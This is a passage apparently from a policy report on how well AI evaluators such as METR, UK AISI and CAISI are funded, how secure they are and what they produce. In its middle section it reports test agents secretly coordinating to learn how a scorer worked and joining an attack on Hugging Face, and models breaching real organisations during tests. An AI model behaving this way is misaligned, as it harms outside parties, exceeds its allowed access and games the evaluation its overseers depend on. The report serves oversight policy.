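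A donor could pay for legal advice or a defence fund, which might cost less than one large evaluation. But reopening a suspended account takes a change in company policy or in the law, so funding the people who negotiate such changes may add more testing than funding another tester.

### Security at a growing evaluator

Evaluators who handle unreleased models are attractive targets. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents that it considered near-misses. In one, in March, a researcher without access to sensitive data was running agents through a web app on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the app silently switched off its login. An attacker found it, asked an agent for the key to METR's account for public models, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, which is more than the whole budget for testing Heron.

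METR hadn't noticed partly because large evaluations made heavy usage and odd error messages seem normal. The credits were also free, so no bill alerted anyone, and METR couldn't set a spending limit on that key. In-kind support can therefore need more careful monitoring than cash.

In May, attackers used agents to probe METR's public systems, apparently seeking money and perhaps access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to reach unpublished data, including some from sensitive models. METR believes nobody took any of this data. It turned off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated, and an evaluator in that position can't do its most important work, whatever its budget.

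Money can buy most of the remedy. METR hired a security lead, planned to hire a full-time engineer, and paid its outside consultants for more work. These costs are largely fixed, so they are much harder for small groups to cover. Assuming basic security for confidential models costs $1 million a year, it would take about 6% of METR's estimated spending, but all of a university group's $1 million budget. Small evaluators could share a secure facility or test confidential models on the developer's premises.

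Good security also slows people down. METR (2026) limits most of its services to approved devices, and lets researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to study. If only three researchers may see a model, their thirty colleagues can't help when the work falls behind. These delays are worth accepting because developers would otherwise refuse access.

### Tests that reached real organisations

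In summer 2026 several evaluators found that their own tests could hurt outsiders. The largest known case was OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). UK AISI's accident happened the same week. METR made an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

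These cases don't support underfunding as an explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the richest organisations that test models, and UK AISI has one of the largest public budgets. The reported causes include misconfigured tests and too much internet access. Representative Jay Obernolte cited the Hugging Face attack when he argued for a larger CAISI budget. The attack can be a good argument for more outside testing even if a lack of money didn't cause it.

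The incidents did reduce capacity afterwards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations. During such a halt, an outside team may have its staff, tasks and budget ready and still be unable to start. Ten specialists who cost $500,000 a year each would cost almost $580,000 over six weeks, even if they had no model to test. A halt may still be right, because a test that attacks a real company fails the "complete well" part of the definition. Contracts for hacking tests should specify who pays the testers if the developer stops the work for safety reasons, because otherwise a small firm has a financial reason to keep quiet about a problem.

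### Why British findings are easier to see

In July 2026 Transformer, a publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, compared what UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, had contributed to two recent model reports. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities, but neither credited CAISI with finding any.

Britain's larger budget is the simplest explanation. The July budget ratio of almost six to one came from Transformer, which also put UK AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's. It counted about $15 million for CAISI that year, from the $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. UK AISI's £66 million is about $88 million, or 5.9 times as much. Counting the loan probably explains why the July ratio was so low.

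If findings were proportional to funding, CAISI would make about 14% of the two institutes' total. Assuming the findings were independent, the chance that CAISI made none of k findings would be about 0.855ᵏ, which is 46% for five findings and 21% for ten. CAISI could therefore easily have found nothing by chance, even if it were just as productive per dollar. This is even more likely because one successful red team often finds several related flaws. Funding could explain the difference, but two reports are far too few to establish that it does.

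A missing credit also doesn't mean CAISI found nothing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that CAISI had tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber capabilities. OpenAI added that some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, and gave government testing by both institutes as an example. The developer also decides what goes into its own report.

Restrictions on publishing explain at least part of the gap. The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June, and CAISI's funding hadn't fallen that month, so funding can't explain why publications suddenly stopped. A budget six times as large wouldn't make unpublished work visible either.

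The two institutes also differ in what happens to their results. UK AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department forced the company to take it offline in June. According to Transformer, the evaluation had little influence on that decision, which came out of a struggle between presidential advisers and business leaders. The test still counts towards CAISI's capacity, because the centre had the staff, the computing and the model, and it finished in time. But it lacked authority, and a larger budget wouldn't have obliged anyone to act on the result.

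Congress could find out how much of the gap is real without spending more money. It could ask OpenAI and Anthropic, privately if necessary, how many vulnerabilities each institute reported over the past year, how serious they were, and how many the companies fixed before release. If CAISI reported few, more staff and money would be a sensible response. If it reported many, the centre needs permission to publish and someone who is required to read its reports.
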